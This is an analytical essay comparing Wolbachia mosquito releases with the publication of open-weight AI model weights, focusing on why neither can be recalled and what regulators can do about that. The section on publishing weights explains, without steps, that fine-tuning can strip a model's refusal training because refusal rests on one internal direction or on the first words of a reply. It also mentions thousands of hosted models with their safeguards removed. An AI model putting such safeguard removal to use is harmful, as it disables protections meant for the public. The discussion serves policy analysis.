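# Regulating releases that cannot be recalled: Wolbachia mosquitoes and open-weight AI models

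## What is released, and why it cannot simply be called back

*Wolbachia* is a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects. Health programmes in Latin America, Asia, Australia and the Pacific breed mosquitoes that carry it and release them in towns and cities, where they mate with wild mosquitoes. After some months, most of the local mosquitoes carry the bacterium and transmit much less dengue. An open-weight AI model is a trained model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter.

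*Wolbachia* mosquitoes and open-weight AI models have almost nothing in common as technologies, but the organisation that releases either cannot collect it again, because the mosquitoes keep breeding and people keep copying the files. Regulators have dealt with this problem for mosquitoes since the first releases, in Australia in 2011. There was little comparable practice for AI models when Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) surveyed the field in *Beyond the Binary* and found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. Comparing the two practices is an analogy that apparently has no literature of its own, so each step needs its own argument.

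### How Wolbachia spreads through a mosquito population

Dengue is a viral fever spread mainly by the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, which also transmits Zika, chikungunya and yellow fever. Utarini, Indriani and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue*, cite estimates of 50 to 100 million symptomatic cases a year. In their view, the usual response of using insecticide and clearing breeding sites has been failing for decades.

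*Wolbachia* lives in up to half of all insect species, but *Aedes aegypti* does not naturally carry it. Researchers take the bacterium from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and inject it into mosquito eggs. If an egg grows into an infected female, her descendants can form a breeding line. The procedure does not alter the genes of the mosquito or the bacterium.

From then on, mosquitoes inherit the infection from their mothers, not their fathers. *The spread of Wolbachia through mosquito populations* (Jiggins, 2017) explains that the bacterium lives in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. A mother's eggs contain her cytoplasm, so nearly all her young have *Wolbachia*.

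Inheritance alone would not make the infection spread. That takes a second effect, cytoplasmic incompatibility. *Wolbachia* in a male modifies his sperm so that embryos die early in development, unless the female carries *Wolbachia* too, in which case a factor in her eggs rescues them. Four matings are possible:

| | Female without *Wolbachia* | Female with *Wolbachia* |
|---|---|---|
| **Male without *Wolbachia*** | Eggs hatch; young do not carry it | Eggs hatch; young carry it |
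| **Male with *Wolbachia*** | Some or all embryos die | Eggs hatch; young carry it |

Female mosquitoes with *Wolbachia* can breed with any male, while uninfected females lose eggs when they mate with infected males, which happens more often as the infection becomes common. Infected females lay fewer eggs, so their advantage outweighs this loss only when the infected share of the population is above a certain level, called the invasion threshold. Above that level, the infection spreads on its own. In a replacement release, a programme releases both males and females to push the infection past the threshold.

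Singapore's programme relies only on the effect shown in the bottom left cell of the table. *Assessing the efficacy of male Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments to reduce dengue incidence* (Ong, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme, which releases only males that have been exposed to X-rays. Wild females that mate with them produce few or no young, so the population shrinks. The effect ends when the releases stop.

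Replacement is useful only if the new mosquitoes are also worse at spreading disease. Scott O'Neill, the biologist who started the main programme, at first hoped to achieve this by shortening their lives, because dengue virus needs time to develop inside a mosquito before a bite can pass it on. A strain of *Wolbachia* nicknamed "popcorn" halved the adult life span of *Aedes aegypti* in the laboratory, but it harmed its hosts too much to persist in the wild.

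According to the World Mosquito Program's *Our story*, the team unexpectedly discovered in 2009 that the bacterium stops dengue virus from replicating in the mosquito. A milder strain, *w*Mel, does this without shortening the mosquito's life much, and it became the programme's main strain. Jiggins reports that in mosquitoes carrying *w*Mel, the virus fails to reach the salivary glands, from which it would enter a person. The reason is still unsettled, but Utarini and colleagues mention a triggered immune response and changes in how cells move cholesterol as possible explanations.

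### From one grant to sixteen countries

O'Neill won a five-year, $6 million grant from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation on 23 December 2004, according to Grand Challenges, the scheme that made the award. The programme in effect dates from 2005. It released its first mosquitoes near Cairns in 2011, then ran field trials in other countries, and took the name World Mosquito Program in 2017. It is now a not-for-profit owned by Monash University in Australia, and says it has reached 17 million people in 16 countries.

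Brazil has gone furthest in making the method routine. Wellcome, a British research charity that has funded the programme since 2016, describes this in *World Mosquito Program*. Brazil's health regulator approved the method in 2022, and the health ministry has since made it part of its dengue strategy. A factory that opened in Curitiba in July 2025 can produce more than 100 million mosquito eggs a week. Its managers plan to cover nearly half the country in ten years.

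Wolbachia can persist in a mosquito population after releases stop, which is the method's main selling point and also makes a release hard to reverse. In and around Medellín, Colombia, releases ran from 2017 to 2024 in an area of more than 3.5 million people. The programme then closed its factory there, but the bacterium is still in the local mosquitoes because they maintain it themselves. In parts of northern Australia, it had lasted up to eight years by 2019 without further releases. This is a bargain for a health ministry, which pays once for continuing protection, but closing the factory or withdrawing the permit does nothing about the mosquitoes that already carry the bacterium.

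### What the mosquitoes achieve

Two randomised trials measured how much a city benefits from the releases. In Yogyakarta, Indonesia, Utarini and colleagues divided 26 square kilometres, home to about 312,000 people, into 24 clusters and randomly chose 12 for releases, which took place during 2017. All 24 clusters kept their ordinary mosquito control. At 18 clinics, the team then enrolled patients aged 3 to 45 who had a recent fever with no obvious cause, and tested their blood for dengue. Patients whose fever had another cause served as the controls.

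Epidemiologists use a test-negative design, which compares where dengue patients live with where patients with other fevers live. *Wolbachia* does not affect fevers that mosquitoes do not transmit, so patients with those fevers show what share of a clinic's patients would come from treated areas if the releases had no effect. If the share is much lower among dengue patients, the releases are the likely reason.

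Dengue was much less common among patients from treated clusters, where 67 of 2,905 had it, than among those from untreated clusters, where 318 of 3,401 did. The odds of dengue were therefore 67 to 2,838 in treated clusters and 318 to 3,083 in untreated ones, which gives an odds ratio of 0.23. Efficacy, which is one minus the odds ratio, was 77.1% (95% confidence interval 65.3% to 84.9%). Efficacy against dengue requiring hospitalization was 86.2%.

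The trial had no placebo, and residents could have learned whether their area was treated, though similar numbers of fever patients came from treated and untreated areas. *Wolbachia* mosquitoes also crossed into the edges of the untreated clusters in the second year. That would tend to shrink the measured difference, so it gives little reason to doubt the result, but it does show that setting a boundary does little to contain a release.

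A trial that recruits at clinics misses people whose infections cause few or no symptoms. The EVITA trial in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, took blood from every participant once a year, whether or not they had been ill, and tested it for antibodies showing a new infection with dengue, Zika or chikungunya. *EVITA Dengue* (Collins, Potter and colleagues, 2022) sets out the protocol. The researchers chose 58 areas around primary schools and randomly assigned half to releases of adult mosquitoes, while ordinary mosquito control continued everywhere. According to Cubo's *Mosquitos com Wolbachia reduzem arboviroses em 68,6%* (2026), the completed trial included 5,757 children aged 6 to 11, with releases from January 2021 to May 2022 and blood samples from 2020 to 2024. That period included the largest dengue epidemic in Brazil's history.

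The researchers presented their results on 21 November 2026 at the annual meeting of the American Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene and plan to submit them to a journal. *Results From Brazilian Trial Build Strong Case for Widespread Deployment* (Davis, 2026), on the society's blog, reports that 4% of tests were positive among children in the release areas, compared with 14% among the other children. Efficacy was 68.5% against dengue and 73.3% against chikungunya. Zika cases were too few to calculate an effect, according to *Scientists report strong new evidence* (The Straits Times, 2026).

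The lower dengue figure does not show that the method worked less well in Brazil, because one trial counted illness and the other counted infections, and the share of mosquitoes with *Wolbachia* also differed. In Yogyakarta the median share in treated clusters was 95.8%. In Belo Horizonte, Nelson, Pereira and colleagues found the bacterium in 45% of the adult mosquitoes they tested from 12 clusters between March and May 2023 (*Comparison of Oviposition and Adult Trapping to Monitor wMel Introgression*, 2026). Three of those clusters had received no releases, so the share in the treated ones was presumably higher, though probably still well below Yogyakarta's. A protective effect of more than two thirds at that coverage, through a record epidemic, is a good result.

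The method reduces dengue but does not eliminate it, and its effect may weaken over time. Albert Ko, one of the trial's leaders, told Davis that it "is not going to be a magic bullet", since transmission continues and outbreaks remain possible. Maurício Nogueira, a virologist on the trial, expects dengue virus to evolve resistance "at some point", although the way *Wolbachia* interferes with the virus may make that difficult. If the virus does evolve resistance, the altered mosquito population will remain but provide less protection.

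### What it means to publish weights

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training uses an enormous amount of computing to adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model's output fits the training data. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can copy them exactly at almost no cost.

Many developers keep those files on their own computers and sell access, so that users send requests over the internet and receive answers. With this hosted access, the provider can watch for misuse, add filters, close accounts and, if a dangerous flaw comes to light, change the model for everybody at once. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of this. Open-weight models, as Özcan and colleagues write, "come with no undo button". People who have downloaded the files run the model on hardware they choose, and the developer receives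 no reports of its use. The developer can take down the download page, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on.

A licence restores little control. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited military use. They also distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source" models. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data or part of the code, so outsiders can use and modify the model but cannot rebuild it. The weights matter most to a regulator because a person needs them to put the model to a new purpose.

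People usually adapt a model to a new purpose by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a modest set of examples at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can make a general model good at one company's paperwork, but it can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have found that refusal often depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity, or on the first few words of its answer, and neither is hard to tamper with. For this reason, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement of release policy by an American AI company, does not count refusals as a durable safeguard once the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

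### Why developers publish weights, and who does

There is a serious case for publishing model weights. People release *Wolbachia* mosquitoes only for the good they do, so a comparison that treats weights only as a hazard is flawed from the start.

Thinking Machines argues that the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, and so should be able to shape their models directly. Every model reflects the assumptions of whoever trained it, and published weights let others inspect and revise those assumptions. Without strong open models, it adds, expertise would be concentrated in a few laboratories, and everyone else would be less able to understand or govern the technology. Thinking Machines publishes weights itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but some of its examples are sound. Researchers learned how shallow refusal training is because they could examine the inner workings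 of open models. OpenAI fine-tuned its open gpt-oss models into safety classifiers, which check material against a written policy, and others can build similar defensive tools.

Permanence is also part of what makes open weights useful, as it is with the mosquitoes. A hospital or university that builds on downloaded weights does not have to worry that the supplier will withdraw the model or suddenly change it.

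The economic gain is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. They also cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on its platform in 2024, almost double the year before. They concede that there are few studies of open-weight models in particular. But the models are clearly in wide use. By mid-2025 the main public repository, Hugging Face, held more than 200,000 text-generating models.

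By late 2026 the publishers range from start-ups to some of the largest companies in the world:

- **Chinese developers** supply many of the strongest open models. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is among the leaders now.
- **Mistral**, in Paris, published the weights of a model with a trillion parameters in October, according to The Next Web (October 2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.
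- **Amazon** followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to the Chinese models.
- **Thinking Machines** has published Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, and **OpenAI**, best known for hosted models, has published gpt-oss.

Developers of open-weight models have different motives. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded text generators of mid-2025 and found that one developer seemed to want only a cheap, efficient small model, while another was openly working towards artificial general intelligence. Some of the models were about 400 times the size of others. A rule that treated them all alike because their weights are public would make little sense.

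The risk grows with what a model can do. Thinking Machines takes its main example from computer security. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic had kept the weights, so it was able to give a small group of trusted organisations early access to prepare their defences. If everybody had such a model, defenders could use it to find and patch vulnerabilities, while attackers could use it to exploit those that remained. Thinking Machines does not claim to know which side would gain more, and it sees similar trade-offs in chemistry and biology.

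As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against taking this as evidence of safety. They are right that we can learn little about much stronger models from the models of 2025. Still, several years of open releases without a catastrophe are evidence against the idea that publishing weights is always reckless.

Neither side of this argument has evidence like that from the trials in Yogyakarta and Belo Horizonte. Health authorities could release mosquitoes in half of a city and compare infections with the other half, because mosquitoes mostly stay near where they hatch. Jiggins reports that *Wolbachia* advanced by 100 to 200 metres a year around Cairns. Published weights can reach every continent within a day, leaving no untreated group for comparison. Recipients can also modify the weights, some with bad intentions,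 whereas hardly anyone would try to breed a more harmful mosquito from one carrying *Wolbachia*.

Before a mosquito release, a regulator works out what could be undone and who has the authority to decide. It estimates the risk and considers whether a more limited release would be enough. Residents give their views, the first releases are small, and traps are used to monitor the results. Which of these steps would still work for releasing a file of AI model weights?

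## Working out what could be undone

Before approving a release, a regulator needs to know what anyone could do if it went badly. Irreversibility has degrees, although people tend to call both kinds of release irreversible. There are fewer options after model weights are published than after *Wolbachia* mosquitoes are released. *Wolbachia* can disappear from a neighbourhood if the release there was too small, and a busy road can stop it from spreading. A programme might also be able to replace a bad strain with a better one.

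Recall means removing the released thing itself, so that the mosquitoes no longer carry the bacterium or nobody has the model file. Reducing its effects does not require a recall. A city can spray insecticide against mosquitoes it cannot recall, and a software company can patch the flaws that someone might find using a published model.

### The invasion threshold

Whether *Wolbachia* stays in a population depends on the invasion threshold, p̂. Turelli and Barton (2017), in *Deploying dengue-suppressing Wolbachia*, use equations that date back to 1959 to calculate it from just two numbers. The first is the reduction in fertility, s_f, which is the fraction of her eggs that a female loses by carrying the bacterium. The second is the strength of cytoplasmic incompatibility, s_h, which is the fraction of embryos that die when an infected male mates with an uninfected female.

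Let p be the share of adult mosquitoes that carry *Wolbachia*, and count an uninfected female's young as 1 when all her embryos survive. An infected female has 1 − s_f young, whichever male she mates with, and practically all of them carry the bacterium. An uninfected female mates with an infected male with probability p, and then loses a fraction s_h of her embryos, so on average she has 1 − s_h p young. Infected and uninfected females do equally well when

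1 − s_f = 1 − s_h p, which gives p̂ = s_f / s_h.

The infection spreads if p is higher than this and declines if p is lower. The share in the next generation, p′, is the infected young divided by all the young:

p′ = p(1 − s_f) / [p(1 − s_f) + (1 − p)(1 − s_h p)]

Researchers have estimated both numbers for *w*Mel, the programme's main strain. Infected females from the Australian towns in the 2011 trials laid about 20% fewer eggs in the laboratory, and incompatible matings seem to kill every embryo. With s_f = 0.2 and s_h = 1, the threshold is 20% of the population.

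Take a town where 10% of the mosquitoes are infected. Infected mothers contribute 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and uninfected mothers 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the infected share of the next generation is 0.08 / 0.89, or about 9%. In a town that starts at 40%, infected mothers contribute 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and uninfected mothers 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the share rises to 0.32 / 0.68, or about 47%. Repeating the calculation gives:

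| Generation | Town starting at 10% | Town starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 9% | 47% |
| 2 | 8% | 57% |
| 3 | 7% | 72% |
| 4 | 6% | 88% |
| 5 | 5% | 98% |

*Aedes aegypti* has about ten generations a year near Cairns, so the table covers roughly six months. In that time the infection spreads to most of the mosquitoes in one town, while the infected share halves in the other, although the biology is the same in both.

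Real populations are more complicated than this, because generations overlap, crowding slows the growth of larvae, and numbers rise and fall with the rains. Turelli and Barton treat p̂ as a useful summary of these effects, and estimates for *w*Mel around Cairns run from about 0.2 to 0.35. The qualitative result, which matters most to a regulator, is that a programme can reverse its release by stopping and waiting while the infected share is below the threshold, but stopping changes very little once the share is above it.

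The fertility cost therefore makes a release easier to undo but also harder to carry out. The life-shortening "popcorn" strain had a threshold far above one half, so wild mosquitoes would move back into any area it took over. That would have reassured a cautious regulator, but it made the strain useless for replacing a population. Turelli and Barton hope researchers will find strains that block viruses well and harm the mosquito less. Such a strain would need smaller releases and cross barriers more easily, but it would also be harder to get rid of for the same reasons.

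### How far a release spreads

Infected mosquitoes wander into neighbouring streets, raise the infected share there above the threshold, and so push the boundary outwards. When incompatibility is complete, Turelli and Barton give the speed of the boundary as

c = σ(½ − p̂) per generation,

where σ measures how far mosquitoes move in a generation. Strictly, it is the standard deviation of that movement along one direction, such as north to south. A plausible value for Cairns is 100 metres. The infection would then advance 30 metres per generation if the threshold is 0.2 and 15 metres if it is 0.35, which comes to between 150 and 300 metres a year. At a threshold of one half the boundary stands still. If the threshold is higher than that, the boundary moves backwards.

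These speeds are very low for something people call invasive. A natural strain of *Wolbachia* spread through Californian fruit flies at about 100 kilometres a year, and Jiggins thinks it probably did the flies little harm or even benefited them. If so, a few flies carried by truck could start a new infection wherever they arrived. When a few *w*Mel mosquitoes are carried the same way, their share of the local population is far below the threshold, so the infection dies out among their descendants. Pests usually escape from a release site by accidental transport, so the threshold is a safeguard, although nobody designed it.

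The threshold also sets a minimum area for a release. Uninfected mosquitoes keep flying in from outside, and they can bring the infected share back down in a small patch because it has a lot of edge for its area. If a release raises the share to 80% and σ is 100 metres, Turelli and Barton put the minimum at about 0.13 square kilometres for a threshold of 0.2. For a threshold of 0.35, they give 0.25 to 0.5 square kilometres, depending on how the bacterium harms its host.

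Releases in 2013 tested this in three Cairns neighbourhoods within two kilometres of one another (Schmidt, Barton and colleagues, 2017, *Local introduction and heterogeneous spatial spread of dengue-suppressing Wolbachia*). Staff released mosquitoes every week from January to April, then checked traps in residents' yards for two years.

| Neighbourhood | Area | Mosquitoes released | Outcome over two years |
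|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Hill | 0.97 km² | 131,420 | Spread at about 186 m a year |
| Parramatta Park | 0.52 km² | 286,379 | Spread at about 110 m a year |
| Westcourt | 0.11 km² | 35,196 | Rose quickly, then shrank |

The share of mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia* rose fast at first in all three neighbourhoods. In Edge Hill and Parramatta Park it had reached 85% by the end of the releases, and over the next 18 months the area where most mosquitoes were infected grew by 70 to 80%. In Westcourt the share fell below 70% from September 2013 and then fluctuated. By the last season, the area there where most mosquitoes were infected was 44% smaller than at its peak.

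Westcourt's small area is a likelier explanation for its failure than a shortage of mosquitoes. It received more than twice as many per square kilometre as Edge Hill, and all three sites began with a similar ratio of released to wild insects. Turelli and Barton had published the theory of minimum areas in 2011, before anyone released mosquitoes at Westcourt. But Westcourt is only one site, and new releases began there in April 2015, so nobody found out whether the infection would have vanished completely. Within the release area, the infected share never fell below any plausible threshold.

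The collapse was also slow, as the theory predicts for a patch just under the minimum size. Turelli and Barton calculate that a patch 5 or 10% too small takes around two years to collapse, while one half the minimum size should be gone in 10 to 15 generations. A regulator who wants a trial to die out on its own should therefore make it much smaller than the minimum, but will learn little from it about what a permanent release would do.

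### A highway that stopped the spread

In 2011 the programme released mosquitoes in Gordonvale, a small town south of Cairns. A major highway separates the town's centre from a suburb called Pyramid Estate, and the nearest houses on either side are about 100 metres apart. The programme released none in Pyramid Estate, but infected mosquitoes turned up there within months.

Mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia* kept arriving in Pyramid Estate, but the infection never became established there. Researchers tested 2,689 mosquitoes from the area between March 2011 and January 2015, and on average 10.6% were infected. In Gordonvale, the share stayed above 95%.

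Turelli and Barton use the 10.6% to estimate the threshold. Infected mosquitoes keep arriving from across the road while the fertility cost keeps removing them, and their share settles where the two balance. In their equations, the share cannot settle above half the threshold, because with any stronger flow of arrivals the infection would take over the whole suburb. An average of 10.6% therefore implies a threshold of at least 21%, close to the 20% that the egg counts suggest. By the same equations, the flow must have been weak, because with a threshold of 25%, the infection would have taken over if more than about 1.6% of the suburb's mosquitoes in each generation had been new arrivals from Gordonvale.

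So a road can contain a release that nothing else would stop. In Cairns, too, the infection crossed Mulgrave Road but stayed at a low level on the far side. A regulator could use such barriers to choose a first site, but should not rely on them too much. Turelli and Barton say that nobody can yet predict which barriers will hold. Schmidt and colleagues found no features of houses or yards that consistently predicted where the infection spread beyond the release areas. A barrier that stops *w*Mel may also fail against a strain with a lower threshold. Turelli and Barton calculate that a wave with a threshold of 0.25 stops where the density of mosquitoes rises to just over twice its previous level, but one with a threshold of 0.1 stops only where it rises more than fivefold.

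### Putting uninfected mosquitoes back

After *Wolbachia* has taken over, a programme could in principle restore the original population by breeding uninfected mosquitoes and releasing enough of them to bring the infected share below the threshold. The infection would then decline without further releases.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 mosquitoes in a town carry *Wolbachia* and that the threshold is 25%. For the 95 infected mosquitoes to make up less than a quarter of the population, the total must exceed 380, so the programme would have to add more than 280 uninfected mosquitoes for every 100 already there. Raising infection from zero to 25% takes about 34 infected mosquitoes per 100. Reversal therefore needs roughly eight times as many insects as the original push to the threshold, even if all of them survive and the programme can release them at once.

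These mosquitoes would also have to include females, which bite, because an infected female has infected young even if her mate is uninfected. Leftwich, Edgington and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in threshold-dependent gene drives for mosquitoes*, conclude that a reversal would take extremely large numbers of both sexes. In the example above, the number of biting females nearly quadruples. The town would have almost three times as many mosquitoes without *Wolbachia*, and so fully able to transmit dengue, as it had before the programme began. A health authority would need a very good reason to do this during a dengue season.

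Geography also makes it harder to bring back uninfected mosquitoes. If *Wolbachia* needs more than 25% of the population to spread, uninfected mosquitoes need more than 75% to retake a place. The rule about speed applies to them too. Because their threshold is above one half, any area they retake shrinks from the edges, however large it is. So nobody could clear an infected city one district at a time, unless each district had a barrier like the Gordonvale highway around it. Turelli and Barton consider swamping implausible outside fairly small, isolated populations.

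They think replacing one strain with another is more plausible. Some strains are incompatible in only one direction. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, for example, females with *w*Mel lose their embryos when they mate with males that carry *w*Ri, but females with *w*Ri can mate safely with *w*Mel males. A replacement strain that is incompatible in this way has the same kind of advantage over the old strain that *w*Mel has over no infection, and a programme could push it past a threshold with an ordinary release.

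Replacing *w*Mel with a second strain would help if *w*Mel turned out to make some other disease worse, or if dengue virus evolved resistance to it. It would not bring back the original mosquitoes. The programme would need a strain that blocks the virus, does little harm to *Aedes aegypti* and has the right incompatibility with *w*Mel. Turelli and Barton take their example from fruit flies and call the search for such strains hit-and-miss. A regulator should probably count replacement as a possible repair, and give it much more weight if a tested second strain already exists when the first release begins.

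Insects sometimes lose *Wolbachia* naturally. Nazareth, Craveiro and colleagues (2020), in *What happens when we modify mosquitoes for disease prevention?*, reviewed 349 articles published up to early 2016. Nine reported that insects or cell lines lost the infection, and three that another strain replaced it naturally. Almost nine in ten of the articles described laboratory work, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens in a city, and no regulator could plan around it. The review also lists 54 articles on genes or microbes that moved between species, mostly involving natural *Wolbachia* infections. If a similar transfer happened after a release, clearing the bacterium from *Aedes aegypti* would not undo it.

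### Other ways to change a wild population

*Wolbachia* is somewhere in the middle of the range of methods, ordered by how easily they can be undone. Male-only releases are the easiest to undo because their effect ends when the releases stop. Leftwich and colleagues compare *Wolbachia* with gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a population even if they do not benefit the animals carrying them.

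In some gene drive designs, crosses between modified and wild insects produce few or no surviving descendants, so whichever type is more common tends to replace the other. In one experiment with caged fruit flies, the modified type took over when it started at 60% of the population or more, and died out when it started at 40% or less. A programme would have to release a large number of modified insects to establish such a drive, but could reverse it by releasing a similar number of wild ones.

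Homing drives, at the opposite end, use gene-editing tools to copy themselves from one chromosome to its partner. Nearly all the offspring inherit them, so a handful of escaped insects may be enough to start an invasion. Leftwich and colleagues expect such drives to cross national borders and possibly change a species permanently. A *Wolbachia* release with a threshold of about 0.3 is much easier to contain, but may be nearly as hard to reverse once the bacterium has spread throughout a large city.

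Published weights would be harder to undo than even a homing drive, which spreads only as the insects breed and can fail if they evolve resistance to it.

### Why weights have no threshold

A population in which 10% of mosquitoes carry *w*Mel will lose the infection if nobody adds more, because 10% is below the threshold for the infection to persist. The equivalent threshold for model files is zero. If only one person still has a copy of a model, that person can upload it, and within a day there can be thousands of identical copies again.

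A programme that removed most of a Wolbachia infection from mosquitoes could leave the rest to disappear, but deleting most copies of a model is not enough, because any remaining copy can be copied again. If 1,000 people had downloaded a model and each somehow had a 99% chance of deleting it, about ten copies would remain on average. If the downloaders acted independently, the chance that no copies remained would be about 1 in 23,000.

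Distance does not slow the spread of a model's weights either, because a file reaches another continent about as quickly as it reaches the next building. There is no equivalent of σ, the mosquitoes' dispersal distance. A country can block a download site, but a traveller can carry the file in on a hard disk, and one copy is enough for it to spread. At Pyramid Estate, by contrast, infected mosquitoes crossed the road for years without establishing Wolbachia on the other side.

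Model weights also have no minimum release size below which they fail to spread. The Westcourt mosquito release shrank because it covered only 0.11 square kilometres, but a developer that tries out a set of weights on a few people cannot rely on the small size of the release to contain it. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 after the company had offered it to approved researchers.

Far fewer people can run the largest open-weight models than small ones, because the largest take up a lot of storage and need expensive hardware. Files also disappear when nobody cares enough to keep them, and many obscure models have probably been lost this way. But regulators worry most about models that somebody badly wants, and those are the least likely to be lost through neglect.

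Releasing model weights is easier to undo than releasing mosquitoes in one respect, because people have to choose to run a model and the older software it replaced is usually still available. A hospital that regrets adopting an open model can stop using it, while someone who lives in Medellín cannot opt out of exposure to the local mosquitoes. Publishing weights is therefore fairly reversible for users who want to stop using the model, and the trouble comes from those who do not.

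### Two withdrawals that failed

In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later. The team had skipped a test for abusive or otherwise toxic output that Microsoft requires before a release. In an apology on 16 April, which Android Authority reproduces, the team said that it had been months since their last release and that they were "unfamiliar with the new release process".

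Users on the model's Hugging Face page noticed within about 20 minutes that the weights had gone. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model in the few hours it was available, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, the public sites Microsoft had just removed it from. The team had published two of the three versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them, so people who put those versions back could point to Microsoft's permission.

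OctoAI, a company that had already begun to offer the largest version on its servers, ran its own toxicity tests after the withdrawal and published them in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Microsoft had withdrawn the model to finish the test before people used it, but a company with a commercial interest in the model was now testing it while it was in use.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had missed a step in its procedure, and there was no sign that the model was unusually dangerous. A developer has a stronger reason to want the files gone when people are misusing the model, and Microsoft withdrew another model for that reason the following year.

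On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a system that turns text into up to 90 minutes of natural speech with as many as four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the code for generating speech. It explains in the project's news log, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It does not describe the misuse, but warns that realistic synthetic speech can be misused for impersonation and fraud.

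The most capable version, VibeVoice-Large, is still easy to find. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a download page for the whole model family, says that Microsoft removed this version on 5 September and that a user had saved it the day before. The page also offers the deleted code, which volunteers restored, and notes that Microsoft's original licence still applies. Another Hugging Face user then duplicated the saved copy and thanked the uploader. One user's copy was enough to keep the model available, without an organised effort to preserve it.

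Microsoft still offers a smaller version of the speech generator in its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face, although it has disabled the online demonstration. This weakens VibeVoice as a test of recall, because a developer that leaves one version up has evidently not decided that the technology is too dangerous to share. But it is hard to see how a more determined attempt would have retrieved the larger file.

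Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours and VibeVoice in less than two weeks, which is quick by the standards of most product recalls. Once the Wolbachia infection in Edge Hill began to spread, it advanced about seven metres a fortnight on average. At that speed, a regulator who discovers a problem with the mosquitoes after a year can still draw a line around the affected streets. But a safeguard that depends on discovering a problem after model weights are published will come too late to affect who has the file.

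### Whether old models stop mattering

One reply is that recall hardly matters because AI models go out of date. Most people who downloaded an open model in 2023 have replaced it with a better one, and an unused file does no harm. If models improve quickly enough, even a bad release might be a problem for only a year or two.

The harm a model can do often depends on which models other people have. A model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous when attackers have it and defenders have nothing as good. Once defenders have used stronger models to find and patch the same flaws, the old model is much less useful to attackers. The same reasoning supports giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

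Other harms do not fade in this way. A speech model that can imitate someone's voice well enough to deceive a relative on the telephone will still be able to do so in five years, unless people or telephone companies have changed how they check who is calling. Dangerous knowledge of chemistry or biology remains dangerous even when a newer model has more of it. For these uses a model only has to be good enough, not the best. So the reply is only as strong as the defences that develop in the meantime, and a regulator would have to assess those defences separately for each kind of harm.

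Another difficulty is that people who give up an old open model often move to a stronger one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers see China's embrace of open weights as closing its gap with the United States in AI. If the newer model can do everything that worried people about the older one, the older one has become unimportant only because the overall situation is worse.

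Replacing one model with another is somewhat like replacing one strain of *Wolbachia* with another, except that the old model remains usable. When a new strain takes over, the old one disappears from the population because the females that carry it fail to reproduce. A new model leaves the old one's files intact, so anyone who prefers the old model, perhaps because its successor has better safeguards, can keep using it.

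### Reducing harm when recall is impossible

People can still try to limit the effects of a release they cannot reverse. Cities with *Wolbachia* mosquitoes continue to use insecticide and clear breeding sites, which kills infected and uninfected mosquitoes alike. This would not restore the original population, but if *w*Mel had an unexpected bad effect, having fewer mosquitoes would reduce it. Health authorities already have the staff, equipment and legal powers for this work, but they would be relying on the same methods they used before the release, with the same weaknesses.

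For weights, the closest equivalent is to make a model harder to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered model that its publisher had openly marketed for cyberattacks. Many similar models stayed up, and in July the site had held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed that one and left the others.

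Removing a listing does not recall the model, but it may still be worthwhile. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering models without safeguards to everybody is a different matter. Many people who would click a download button would not search for a hidden copy or learn to alter a model themselves. It is unknown how many people removal stops, but they are presumably the less capable ones. A regulator could reasonably count it as a way to reduce casual misuse, but should not expect it to hold back a well-funded group.

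Legitimate users can be slow to give up a model too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, compares them with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to spend billions of dollars removing it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the argument that removing the models once they are established would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

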